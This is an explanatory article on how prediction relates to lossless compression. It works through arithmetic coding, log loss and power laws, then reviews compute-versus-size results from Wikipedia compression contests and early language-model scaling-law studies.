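# How prediction and lossless compression improve with more compute

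## Why does better prediction make a file smaller?

Lossless compression, used in ZIP archives and PNG images, rewrites a file in fewer bits from which another program can restore the original exactly. Every lossless compressor has a model, explicit or implicit, that assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, and a coder that turns those probabilities into bits. Mahoney (2010), in the programmers' handbook *Data Compression Explained*, calls coding a solved problem, since efficient coders already come very close to the theoretical limit. Modelling is not solved, because no program can find the best model for every file. Strong compressors therefore differ from weak ones mostly in how well they predict.

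A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is also a next-symbol predictor. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, so that it gives high probability to the text that follows. The number of bits a predictor needs to store a given text therefore measures how well both compressors and language models predict. Two bodies of evidence on how much prediction improves with more compute (the number of arithmetic operations used) rely on this measure. One is public contests in which programmers compete to shrink a fixed file. The other is the "scaling laws" of language models, which are curves that researchers fit to prediction error as they increase a model's size, training data or compute.

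### From a probability to a number of bits

Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the ideal code length for an event of probability p is −log2 p bits. That is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, ten bits for 1/1024, and about 0.0145 bits for 0.99.

Short codes are scarce. If the code 0 stands for one symbol, no other code can begin with 0, or a decoder could not tell where one code ends and the next begins. This code therefore uses up half of all possible bit strings. A two-bit code uses up a quarter, and a code of L bits uses up 2^(−L). Probabilities also have a fixed total, and the average code length is shortest when each symbol's share of the bit strings equals its probability. For a symbol with probability p, setting 2^(−L) equal to p gives L = −log2 p.

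No lossless compressor can shrink every file, because there are 2^n different files of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones. Mahoney calculates that fewer than 0.4% of files can be shortened by even one byte. Text, program code and photographs are among the few predictable files, and they shrink when a compressor's model gives those files most of the probability.

The probability of a whole file is the probability of the first symbol, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the ideal length of the file is the sum of −log2 p over all its symbols. A model saves one bit each time it raises the probability of the right symbol from 0.25 to 0.5.

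Huffman coding, the older method used in ZIP, cannot quite reach these lengths because it gives every symbol a whole number of bits. In Mahoney's example, a model gives each digit of π a probability of 0.1. The ideal length is 3.32 bits per digit, but a Huffman code averages 3.4. This waste is small, but it grows as prediction improves. The near-certain symbol above should take 0.0145 bits, but a Huffman code for single symbols uses at least one.

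### Arithmetic coding on a four-letter word

Arithmetic coding avoids the rounding by giving one code to the entire message. It represents the message as a stretch of the number line between 0 and 1 and narrows that stretch with each symbol. Suppose the alphabet has only the letters A, E, S and T, and the message is SEAT. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Step | Probabilities of A, E, S, T | Letter | Interval afterwards | Width | Bits written |
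|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | S | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | E | 0.58 to 0.78 | 0.2 | none |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | A | 0.58 to 0.66 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.8 | T | 0.596 to 0.66 | 0.064 | 100 |

At step 1 the encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 in alphabetical order. A gets 0 to 0.3, E gets 0.3 to 0.5, S gets 0.5 to 0.9 and T gets the rest. The letter is S, so the encoder keeps 0.5 to 0.9. Every number in that range starts with a 1 in binary, so the encoder can output the first bit immediately. At step 2 it divides 0.5 to 0.9 in the new proportions and keeps the share for E, 0.58 to 0.78. This range extends to both sides of 0.75, where the second binary digit changes from 0 to 1, so the encoder can't output the second bit yet. After A the range is entirely below 0.75, and the encoder outputs the second bit, 0. After T the range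 is 0.596 to 0.66, and the encoder looks for the shortest string of bits that stays inside it whatever bits follow. That string is 10100, which covers 0.625 to 0.65625. SEAT now takes five bits, against 32 as ordinary text.

The decoder has the same model and reverses the steps. It divides the line at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, finds 0.625 in the third part and writes S. It then uses S to compute the second set of probabilities, divides the range from 0.5 to 0.9 in those proportions, finds 0.625 in the part for E, and so on. It also needs a stored length or an end-of-file symbol to stop at the right place.

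The final width, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.064, is the probability the model gave to the whole word. The word's ideal code length is −log2 0.064, or 3.97 bits. The extra bit comes from rounding, which happens only once per message. By the formula in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), the overhead stays below two bits however long the message is, plus a negligible amount for the finite precision of the arithmetic. A model that had learned nothing about English would give each letter a probability of 0.25 every time, end with an interval 1/256 wide and need eight bits. Better prediction leaves a wider interval, which takes fewer bits to specify.

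Poor probabilities make the file longer, but the decoder still recovers every letter as long as it computes exactly the same numbers as the encoder. This is hard to guarantee with neural networks. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (Adler and Tang, 2026) explains that graphics chips may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding, and small differences can grow as they pass through the network. A single wrongly decoded token (a word fragment, the unit in which language models process text) then alters the context for all the tokens after it. The paper's method rounds probabilities to shared values and uses some extra bits to make both machines choose the same ones.

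### Log loss, entropy and the gap between them

Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what came next. With base-2 logarithms, it is the compressed length per symbol in bits. Language-model developers minimise log loss in training, so they already train for maximum compression, as Delétang and colleagues point out. Minimising log loss is also equivalent to maximum likelihood in statistics, because the model with the shortest code for a sample is the one that makes the sample most probable. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) builds a family of learning methods on this equivalence.

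Entropy is the expected value of −log2 p when p is the true probability of each outcome, and Shannon proved that no decodable code can have a shorter average length. Cross-entropy is the expected value of −log2 p when the outcomes come from the true source but p comes from the model. Cross-entropy minus entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, so the expected loss cannot fall below the entropy.

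Suppose a source emits 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, independently for each symbol. Its entropy is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits per symbol. An underconfident model that assigns 0 and 1 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a cross-entropy of 0.854 bits per symbol, so its divergence is 0.132 bits. An overconfident model that assigns 0.95 and 0.05 has a higher cross-entropy, 0.924 bits, because encoding each 1 takes 4.3 bits.

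Researchers can calculate the log loss, entropy and divergence for a toy source because they know its true distribution. Nobody knows the true distribution of English, so there they can measure only the log loss. They must estimate how much of it is entropy, which no amount of compute will remove, and how much is divergence, which a better model could still reduce.

### Nats, tokens, bytes and percentages

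Language-model papers usually report loss in nats per token. A nat is the unit that results from natural logarithms, and one nat equals 1/ln 2, or 1.443, bits. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.8 nats per token on a text with an average of 4 bytes per token. Then:

- 1.8 × 1.443 = 2.60 bits per token
- 2.60 / 4 = 0.649 bits per byte
- 0.649 / 8 = 8.1% of the original size, since an uncompressed byte takes 8 bits

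The last figure is the compression rate, and lower is better. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), a benchmark that scores language models by how well they would compress newly published text, converts nats per byte directly to this rate by multiplying by 100/(8 ln 2), about 18.03. On the benchmark's news articles from July 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached 8.0%, so the example is realistic.

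Dividing by bytes matters because models cut text into tokens differently. A second model with a higher loss, 2.0 nats per token, still makes a smaller file than the first if its tokens average 4.6 bytes, because it then needs only 0.627 bits per byte, a rate of 7.8%. The rate Tan and colleagues report is an ideal code length, which leaves out the coder's tiny overhead and the large amount of storage the model itself takes up.

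### Online and offline compression

In online compression, the model starts untrained and learns from the file as it goes. For example, a simple model for a file of As and Bs counts how often each letter has appeared, adds one to each count, and converts the results to probabilities. For the sequence AAAAAAA, it gives the successive letters probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8. The product is 1/8, so the seven letters take three bits, compared with seven bits under a fixed fifty-fifty model. The decoder keeps the same counts from the letters it has already recovered, so the encoder doesn't need to send it the model.

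Offline compression uses a model trained beforehand on other data, and the compressor and decompressor must each hold a copy of its weights. Adler and Tang trace the distinction to Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil, who in the 1990s trained a small neural network to predict the next character and used it to compress text. An offline model avoids the longer codes that an online model produces before it has learned much, but its weights may fill many gigabytes. The two approaches overlap somewhat, since a language model with frozen weights still adapts to the text it has just processed, and its predictions usually improve as a document goes on.

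An online neural compressor has to repeat all of its training whenever somebody unpacks the file. The developer trains an offline model only once, but the network must run for every token during both packing and unpacking. *Information Capacity* (2025), which compares open models by how well they compress text relative to the compute they use, finds that larger models compress better but need more compute to run.

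Compressors that use language models are slow in practice. In tests for *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* (2026), a public one decoded Wikipedia text at 14.3 kilobytes per second, or about 19 hours per gigabyte. Roughly two thirds of that time went on arithmetic coding and copying probabilities between chips, so elapsed time is a poor measure of the compute used for prediction. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) reports that such systems shrink program code 11.2-fold (to about 9% of its original size), against 3.06-fold (about 33%) for the standard compressor zstd, but still recommends them mainly for data that is written once and seldom read.

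Some bytes benefit less than others from a large network. *Nacrith* (2026) describes a compressor that pairs a language model with a table of short token sequences, which takes little compute to use. The compressor skips the language model whenever the table's prediction is confident enough. On highly compressible text, it skipped the model for 30–70% of tokens, and the files also got smaller.

More compute can also go toward more memory and a longer context, which is the amount of earlier text that a predictor can use. Delétang and colleagues tested the effect of context on ordinary compressors with enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The program gzip reduced the file to 32.3% of its size, but only to 48.1% when they cut the file into separate pieces of 2,048 bytes. LZMA2, which can use text from much further back, went from 23.0% to 50.0%. Language models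 also compress better with more context. On scientific papers, Tan and colleagues found that the compression rate (lower is better) of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, fell by about 0.43 percentage points with each doubling of the position in the document, between 1 and 32 kibibytes. However, the running time of a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, grows with the square of the context length.

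### What a power law looks like

Most results on compute and prediction are power laws. A power law is a relation y = a·x^(−b), in which multiplying x by a fixed factor always divides y by a fixed factor. Let x be compute in arbitrary units, with a = 4 and b = 0.301. Ten times the compute then halves y, because 10^(−0.301) ≈ 0.5. The right-hand columns add a constant of 1.

| x | y | log10 y | y + 1 | log10 (y + 1) |
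|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.602 | 5 | 0.699 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.301 | 3 | 0.477 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.301 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | −0.301 | 1.5 | 0.176 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | −0.602 | 1.25 | 0.097 |

On plain axes, both curves drop steeply and then become nearly flat. But y still halves with each tenfold increase in x, so its flat tail does not mean that progress has stopped. On logarithmic axes, y is a straight line with slope −0.301, because log₁₀ y falls by 0.301 with each tenfold increase in x. The curve for y + 1 levels off, because its logarithm falls by 0.222, then 0.176, 0.125 and 0.079.

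Language model researchers call the constant the loss floor, or irreducible loss, and the part above it the excess loss. Subtracting the floor makes the line straight again only if the floor is correct. If we subtract 0.8 instead of 1 in this example, the steps still shrink, from 0.281 to 0.192, as though progress were slowing. Most scaling studies have to estimate the floor and the exponent from the same data. Tan and colleagues, for example, estimate both by fitting the compression rates of 80 models to a power law in the number of parameters plus a constant.

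### From a compressor back to a predictor

A compressor can also be used as a predictor, though not always a good one. If it stores a string in c bits, one can treat 2^(−c) as the string's probability. To predict the next symbol, one appends each candidate to the string, compresses the result and compares the lengths. A candidate that adds one bit gets half the weight of one that adds none. Delétang and colleagues tried this with gzip. Given 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords, the gzip predictor produced near-random letters, while DeepMind's language model Chinchilla continued with grammatical sentences about peers.

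*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, October 2026) proves that next-token predictors are equivalent to monotone compressors, which preserve dictionary order. If one message comes before another alphabetically, so does its code. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out its intervals in order. A predictor whose expected loss over a whole message is within δ bits of the optimum can be converted into a monotone compressor within δ + 2 bits of the optimum, and a monotone compressor within δ bits can be converted into a predictor that is also within δ bits. Both conversions run in polynomial time.

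The second construction feeds random bits to the decompressor. A code of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so the message it encodes appears with at least that probability. Computing the probability of a next token requires finding the share of random strings that decode to messages with a given beginning. Because the compressor preserves order, those strings form one unbroken block, and a binary search finds its two ends quickly. Without the order, they could be scattered among exponentially many others.

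This method adds extra bits for its inaccuracy only once per message, whereas the append-and-compare method can add them at every token. Suppose the true odds are always 0.6 to 0.4. Code lengths in whole bits can represent only ratios such as 1 to 1 or 2 to 1. The closest choice, 2 to 1, wastes about 0.014 bits per token, or 14,000 bits over a million tokens.

Mazor and colleagues also show that the ordering condition is needed. Their counterexample uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches n random bits, the seed, into 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Let each message consist of the generator's output followed by the seed. A compressor can store only the seed, which takes n bits and matches the entropy exactly. An efficient predictor working from left to right can't distinguish the first 2n bits from random ones, so its loss exceeds the optimum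 by almost n bits or more.

Such generators exist if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. Modern cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. The ordering condition is necessary if and only if a slightly weaker kind exists, one that is hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths but perhaps not for all. If the weaker kind does not exist, any efficient compressor yields a predictor that is nearly as good, with a small statistical error.

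Mazor and colleagues suggest that the missing order explains why predictors built from compressors have done poorly in experiments. That is probably only part of the explanation, because even a faithful conversion of gzip would give a weak predictor. Gzip reduces enwik9 to 32.3% of its size, while the largest Chinchilla model reduces it to 8.3%, not counting the size of the model.

Any model that computes its probabilities reproducibly can be turned into a compressor, including the language models now in use. Compression contests and loss measurements depend only on this step. For the reverse step, from compressor to predictor, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey the links between learning and the difficulty of finding short descriptions. They conclude that the known results give no guarantees yet for concrete large language models.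 They also warn that a good overall compression rate does not in general make the next-token probabilities accurate. The rate is an average, so it can hide large errors after particular prefixes.

The closest positive result in the survey by Goldberg and colleagues, from Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima, concerns compression in short blocks, each described with the help of the blocks before it. A source can be compressed close to its entropy in this way if and only if an efficient program can generate it symbol by symbol. The proof covers only a fixed level of accuracy, because the running time grows roughly as n^(1/ε) for messages of length n and an error of ε. The survey lists as open problems whether the equivalence holds at high accuracy, and whether such results can turn a compression score into a guarantee about the text a real model generates.

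## How much has extra compute bought in compression contests?

Programmers have competed since 2006 to compress the same Wikipedia text. Their entries take anywhere from a few nanoseconds per byte to more than a million, so the public results offer evidence of how prediction improves with compute. The entries also differ in algorithm, memory and hardware, which makes the effect of compute hard to isolate.

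### Two contests on one file

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks lossless compressors by how small they make enwik9. The score is the size of the compressed file plus a zip archive of the decompressor, so nobody gains by hiding the text inside the program. The table lists time and memory, but neither affects the rank, and an entry may run for a week. Many authors time their programs on their own machines. Mahoney's *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* requires that the public be able to download the programs and verify the results.

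According to Mahoney, in *About the Test Data*, the test file enwik9 comes from the Wikipedia XML dump of 3 March 2006, so it contains markup, links, timestamps and user names as well as prose. The file is a billion bytes long, so a speed of 101 nanoseconds per byte means 101 seconds for the whole file.

The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter launched in August 2006, pays money for smaller files but limits computing resources. Each program must finish in 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on the Geekbench 5 speed test. The committee's Lenovo laptop scores about 1,427 on one core, which allows 49 hours. Programs may use 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, but no GPU (the type of chip that runs most neural networks). An entry must beat the record by at least 1%, and the award is €500,000 times the fraction by which it beats the record.

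The Hutter Prize also counts the compressor's size, so its 2024 winner, fx2-cmix, has a total of 110.79 MB under the prize's rules and 110.35 MB on Mahoney's benchmark.

### How the main kinds of compressor work

*tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) adds a stage before prediction and coding that transforms the text. Older compressors do most of their work in the transformation, and newer ones in the prediction.

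Dictionary compressors such as gzip and xz replace a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. In "the cat sat on the mat", the second "the" and the space after it become "copy 4 characters from 15 back". The compressor searches the earlier text for matches, but the decompressor only copies. Gzip searches the last 32 kilobytes, while xz with a one-gibibyte dictionary can find a match anywhere in enwik9. Xz takes 58 times as long as gzip to compress the file, but only slightly longer to decompress it (20 nanoseconds per byte against 17).

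Block-sorting compressors such as bzip2 and bsc rearrange text before encoding it. The Burrows–Wheeler transform lists every rotation of a block, sorts the list alphabetically and keeps the last letter of each row, so BANANA becomes NNBAAA. In English text, sorting groups the rows that start with "he", many of which end in "t", so the output has long stretches in which a few letters dominate. A simple coder compresses these stretches well, and the decoder can reverse the sorting exactly. Most of the computing resources go to sorting the block and holding it in memory.

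Prediction by partial matching (PPM), which John Cleary and Ian Witten introduced in 1984, predicts the next character by counting which characters have followed the last few. If "e" has followed "th" eight times and "a" has followed it twice, PPM gives "e" a high probability, "a" a lower one, and reserves a little for characters that haven't yet followed "th". If "i" comes next, the program codes an escape symbol and tries again with the shorter context "h". The decoder has to do the same counting, so decompression takes about as long as compression. The program ppmd takes 880 nanoseconds per byte to compress and 895 to decompress.

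Context mixing uses many contexts instead of choosing one. According to Mahoney, who began the PAQ family of programs, many models in PAQ independently predict the next bit and a small neural network combines their predictions. The combined probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a weighted sum of the models' log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose two models predict a 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and each has a weight of 0.5. Then s = 0.5 × 2.197 + 0.5 × 0.405 = 1.301, and the combined probability is 0.786.

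After each bit, the mixer adjusts every weight by a learning rate times the error times that model's log-odds. If the bit was a 1, the error is 0.214. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.547 and 0.509, so the more confident model's weight rises more. The program repeats these steps for every model, eight times per byte. Byron Knoll's cmix, which he has developed since 2014, adds more models and layers of mixing and, since 2016, an LSTM (a neural network that carries a memory from one symbol to the next).

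Fabrice Bellard's NNCP converts the text to a vocabulary of about 16,000 symbols and predicts the next symbol with one neural network that learns online, rather than with hand-built models. The network was an LSTM in the 2019 versions and has been a transformer since 2021, with 199 million parameters in version 3.

### Size against time

The table takes eleven entries from Mahoney's March 2026 ranking. Sizes leave out the decompressor, which is under 1 MB in every case.

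| Program | Method | enwik9, MB | Compression, ns per byte | Memory, MB | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip 1.3.5 | dictionary | 322.6 | 101 | 1.6 | older PC |
| bzip2 1.0.2 | block sorting | 254.0 | 379 | 8 | older PC |
| xz 5.2.1 | dictionary | 197.3 | 5,876 | 6,000 | Core i7, 1.7 GHz |
| ppmd J1 | PPM | 184.0 | 880 | 256 | older PC |
| bsc 3.25 | block sorting | 163.9 | 23 | 5,000 | Core i7, 5 GHz, all cores |
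| zpaq 6.42 | context mixing | 142.3 | 6,699 | 14,000 | two Xeons |
| durilca'kingsize | PPM | 127.4 | 1,398 | 13,000 | Core 2 Quad, 3.8 GHz |
| paq8px v206 | context mixing | 124.7 | 291,916 | 28,151 | Core i9, up to 5.5 GHz |
| phda9 1.8 | context mixing | 116.5 | 86,182 | 6,319 | Core i7-7700K |
| cmix v21 | context mixing with LSTM | 108.0 | 622,949 | 30,950 | Core i7-7700K |
| NNCP v3.2 | transformer | 106.6 | 241,871 | 7,600 | RTX 3090 GPU |

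No single power law relates compressed size to running time across gzip, durilca'kingsize and cmix v21. From gzip to durilca'kingsize, the time rises 13.8-fold and the size falls by 61%, which gives a slope on logarithmic axes of log(127.4/322.6) divided by log(1,398/101), or −0.35. From durilca'kingsize to cmix v21, the time rises another 446-fold but the size falls by only 15%, a slope of −0.03. Ten times the compute would cut the file by 56% at the steeper slope and by 6% at the shallower one.

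A power law plus a constant passes through all three points, but it has three adjustable parameters and can usually be made to fit three points. The fit gives an exponent of 0.91 and a loss floor of 107.9 MB. That floor is wrong, since NNCP is already below it and a program from 2026 is at 89 MB. A floor fitted to the best programs so far will tend to land just below their results.

The steep part of the curve reflects gzip's inefficiency more than the benefit of extra compute. Bsc produces a file half the size of gzip's in a quarter of the time. Bsc ran on a much faster machine, but even if all eight cores were busy throughout, it would have used 184 core-nanoseconds per byte, less than twice gzip's time. It also uses 5 GB of memory, compared with gzip's 1.6 MB. Starting from bsc, the slope to durilca'kingsize is only −0.06 by elapsed time, or −0.12 by core time.

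Running time is also a misleading measure of compute when the hardware differs. NNCP v3.2 takes 39% as long as cmix v21, but it runs on a GPU with 10,496 cores and performs more arithmetic. Knoll's LSTM compressor tensorflow-compress v4 took 81 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Its 2026 successor, jax-compress, also an LSTM, took 31 hours on a Google TPU and produced a file within 0.2% of the same size. The newer program also sorts the Wikipedia articles into a more helpful order, so the chip may not account for all of the time saved.

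### One program with more compute

Runs of one program on one machine show the effect of compute more clearly. The next table lists five cases in which a compressor's author or user gave it more work to do and little else changed. The tufazip figures come from Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*. Tufazip, Tommy He's compressor at Tufa Labs, is a 163-million-parameter transformer that learns online from a small pretrained start.

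| Program | What changed | Time or compute | Size | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paq8pxd v15 (enwik8) | more models | ×4.6 | −7.8% | −0.054 |
| zpaq | setting 4 to setting 5 | ×5.1 | −6.1% | −0.038 |
| cmix v11 to v12 | LSTM added | ×1.5 | −1.0% | −0.025 |
| NNCP v2 to v2.1 | 56 to 187 million parameters | ×1.6 | −1.8% | −0.037 |
| tufazip | more retraining on earlier text | ×1.4 | −1.2% | −0.036 |

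The slopes lie between −0.025 and −0.054, which is surprisingly close for programs that work so differently. If they held over a tenfold increase in compute, a file would become 6% to 12% smaller, but none of these runs covers more than about a fivefold range.

Mahoney produced the zpaq figures in a series of runs on one laptop. Zpaq's slope is much steeper at its low settings, where the program changes its method along with its effort. Between settings 1 and 3, processor time rose from 78 to 442 seconds and the file shrank from 314.1 MB to 189.9 MB, a slope of −0.29. Between settings 3 and 4, the slope was −0.05. Even within one program, then, extra compute helps less once the program has used the regularities that take little compute to find.

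Zpaq can also produce a smaller file in less processor time. At setting 5 it splits the file into 64 MB blocks and compresses them in parallel, which takes 7,114 seconds of processor time and produces 168.6 MB. When Mahoney had it treat the file as a single block, it took 3,971 seconds. The result was 153.6 MB, smaller because every part of the file could draw on everything before it. PAQ also benefits from more memory. Raising paq8l's memory from 435 MB to 1,643 MB made the compressed enwik8 3.3% smaller and added less than 2% to the time. Much of the improvement in the ranking that appears to come from compute comes from memory.

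Larger networks soon stop helping when they can learn only from the file being compressed. Tom's Hardware reports that a 267-million-parameter version of tufazip did slightly worse on enwik9 than a 188-million-parameter one. On enwik8, which is a tenth of the same text, the gains levelled off at about 77 million parameters.

Results on the two test files give a rough estimate of how much more text helps. Cmix v21 compresses enwik8 to 14.6% of its size and enwik9, which is ten times as long, to 10.8%, a 26% reduction in rate. Part of this reduction comes from the later text being easier to compress. Gzip can't learn anything from text more than 32 kilobytes back, yet its rate still falls by 11%, from 36.4% to 32.3%. If easier text lowers cmix's rate by the same 11%, having ten times as much text to learn from lowers it by about another 17%. This correction is crude, because the passages that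 are easy for gzip may not be easy for cmix. Still, the estimate is larger than the 6% to 12% reduction from ten times the compute on a fixed file.

### Better programs at the same cost

Programmers have greatly improved some compressors without increasing their running time. Knoll tested cmix v14 (November 2017) and cmix v21 (September 2024) on the same type of machine, and each took a little over a week. The compressed file shrank from 119.0 MB to 108.0 MB, or 9.3%. At the slopes above, a tenfold increase in compute would have produced about the same reduction. NNCP improved faster. Version 3.2 came out less than three years after version 2, and on the same graphics card it produces a file 6.7% smaller in 22% less time. In between, Bellard made the code about three times as fast and used much of the time saved to run a larger model.

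Some of this progress is specific to enwik9. Artemiy Margaritov's starlit, a prize winner in 2021, moves similar articles next to each other before compressing them. The decompressor restores the original order by sorting the titles alphabetically. Knoll adopted the idea in cmix v19, along with other changes from prize entries, and the compressed size of enwik9 fell by 3.7% at almost the same running time. The compressed size of enwik8 fell by 345 bytes out of 14.8 million. The prize rules allow programs that work on no other file, but a language model could not use reordering to predict new text.

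Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, a talk on the contest, thinks recent entries are probably overfitted to enwik9, though PAQ8 doesn't appear to be. From v14 to v21, cmix's compression of enwik8 improved by only 3.9%, less than half its gain on enwik9, which is consistent with overfitting.

The largest jump came in 2026. In March, NNCP v3.2 still led Mahoney's ranking with a total of 107.26 MB. By November, according to Tom's Hardware, cmix-neif 2.0 had reached 89.35 MB, a 17% reduction. The previous 16% reduction took about fourteen years, from durilca'kingsize in 2009 to NNCP v3.2 in 2023. Cmix-neif ran for 49 hours on four processor cores, while cmix v21 took 173 hours. If all four cores were busy throughout, cmix-neif used 197 core-hours, so total processor time may not have fallen, but it can't have risen by much.

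Tufazip took 7.3 days on two Nvidia B200 GPUs and finished at 105.39 MB, 18% larger than cmix-neif's result on four ordinary CPU cores. Tufazip uses a neural network as its only predictor, while all twelve entries that ranked above it in November combine a transformer with hand-built models. On a file of this size, the hand-built models seem to help more than the extra hardware, perhaps because they learn useful statistics from far less text than a network needs. Running times leave out any training that developers did in advance, which can amount to many hours of compute for a package with pretrained weights.

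### The Hutter Prize record under fixed limits

The Hutter Prize should be the best place to see progress at constant compute. Its *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists the records below. I calculated the bits per byte from the total sizes.

| Date | Program | File | Total size, MB | Bits per byte | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | paq8f (baseline) | enwik8 | 18.32 | 1.466 | 5 hours |
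| September 2006 | paq8hp5 | enwik8 | 17.07 | 1.366 | 5 hours |
| May 2007 | paq8hp12 | enwik8 | 16.48 | 1.319 | 9 hours |
| May 2009 | decomp8 | enwik8 | 15.95 | 1.276 | about 9 hours |
| November 2017 | phda9 | enwik8 | 15.28 | 1.223 | about 5 hours |
| July 2019 | phda9 1.8 (baseline) | enwik9 | 116.67 | 0.933 | about 23 hours |
| May 2021 | starlit | enwik9 | 115.35 | 0.923 | about 50 hours |
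| July 2023 | fast cmix | enwik9 | 114.16 | 0.913 | 43 hours |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | enwik9 | 112.58 | 0.901 | about 50 hours |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | enwik9 | 110.79 | 0.886 | 99% of the limit |

On enwik8, the record fell 17% in under twelve years, or about 1.5% a year, from 1.466 bits per character to 1.225 by the Hutter Prize's figures (1.223 from the exact file size). Alexander Rhatushnyak won all four awards. On enwik9, the total size fell 5% in five years, or about 1% a year.

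The contest's limits did not keep compute constant. The prize committee estimated enwik8 times for a 2 GHz Pentium 4 until 2010 and for a 2.7 GHz Core i7 from 2017, so five hours in 2017 meant far more arithmetic than five hours in 2006. The enwik9 baseline used less than half the time of later winners. At NNCP's slope of −0.037, doubling the time makes a file 2.5% smaller, which would account for half of the 5% reduction since 2019. Comparing starlit with fx2-cmix is fairer because both ran close to the limits. From the first to the second, the total size fell by 4.0% in a little over three years.

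The time limit has also risen, from 50,000/T hours in 2021 to 70,000/T now. In *Re: HKCP Time*, a thread on the prize's mailing list, Hutter and Mahoney (2021) discuss two entries that ran close to or over the 2021 limit. Hutter accepted starlit although it took 67 hours on one test machine, where the limit was 60. He rejected Knoll's entry, cmix-hp, as too slow. Cmix-hp kept a 21.4 GB model partly on disk to get around the memory limit, and its file was 1.1% smaller than starlit's.

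Under a time limit, faster code helps as much as a better model, because the programmer can use the time saved for more prediction. Saurabh Kumar won the 2023 award with fast cmix, which is mainly a faster version of starlit and cmix-hp. *fx2-cmix*, the project page for Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's winning 2024 entry, describes changes to the modelling instead: a language-processing stage, a revised dictionary step, a single-pass transformation of the Wikipedia markup and a new article order.

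The 2026 submission cmix-obias builds on cmix-lex, Ibrahim Marcouch's extension of fx2-cmix. Its developers made the program 76% faster through fifteen optimisations and used the time saved to run a larger LSTM mixer. They also added a small pre-trained correction network, which takes up 23,002 bytes. In late June 2026 the Hutter Prize still listed fx2-cmix as its latest winner, so neither cmix-lex nor cmix-obias had won by then. To win, a new entry must be smaller than 109,685,197 bytes and then go through at least 30 days of public comment. Cmix-neif 2.0 is about 20 MB below that threshold, but its published time of 49 hours on four cores isn't enough to show whether it meets the prize's time and memory limits.

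## How does a language model's loss fall with size, data and compute?

Scaling-law studies change fewer things at a time than the compression contests do. Researchers train one kind of network many times, varying its number of parameters N, its number of training tokens D and its training compute C, and fit a curve to the log loss. The models are offline, and the loss does not include the bits needed to store their weights.

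### The early power laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained networks on larger and larger parts of a billion-word English corpus, searching for the best network size at each step (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). The loss of their word-predicting networks fell as D^(−0.066), where D is the amount of training text, so ten times the text cut the loss by 14%. For character-predicting networks, the loss fell as D^(−0.094), a cut of 19%. Classical learning theory had suggested D^(−0.5) or D^(−1), and at D^(−0.5) the cut would have been 68%.

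Changing the network's design or its optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) mostly shifted the loss curve without changing its exponent much. Two quite different designs of word model had almost the same exponent. Switching the optimizer to Adam lowered the character models' loss by about 5% at every data size, but raised the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a transformer's loss falls with size, data and compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell with the number of parameters N as N^(−0.076) when data was plentiful, and with the number of training tokens D as D^(−0.095) when the model was large. It fell with training compute C as C^(−0.050) when the model size was the best one for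 each compute budget. Under these conditions, doubling the parameters lowered the loss by 5%, and using ten times the compute lowered it by 11%. The shape of the network mattered little, as a model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrow layers.

Later work corrected two parts of this result. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss with no floor, although they noted the loss must eventually flatten. They also concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer following that rule would make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several models after it.

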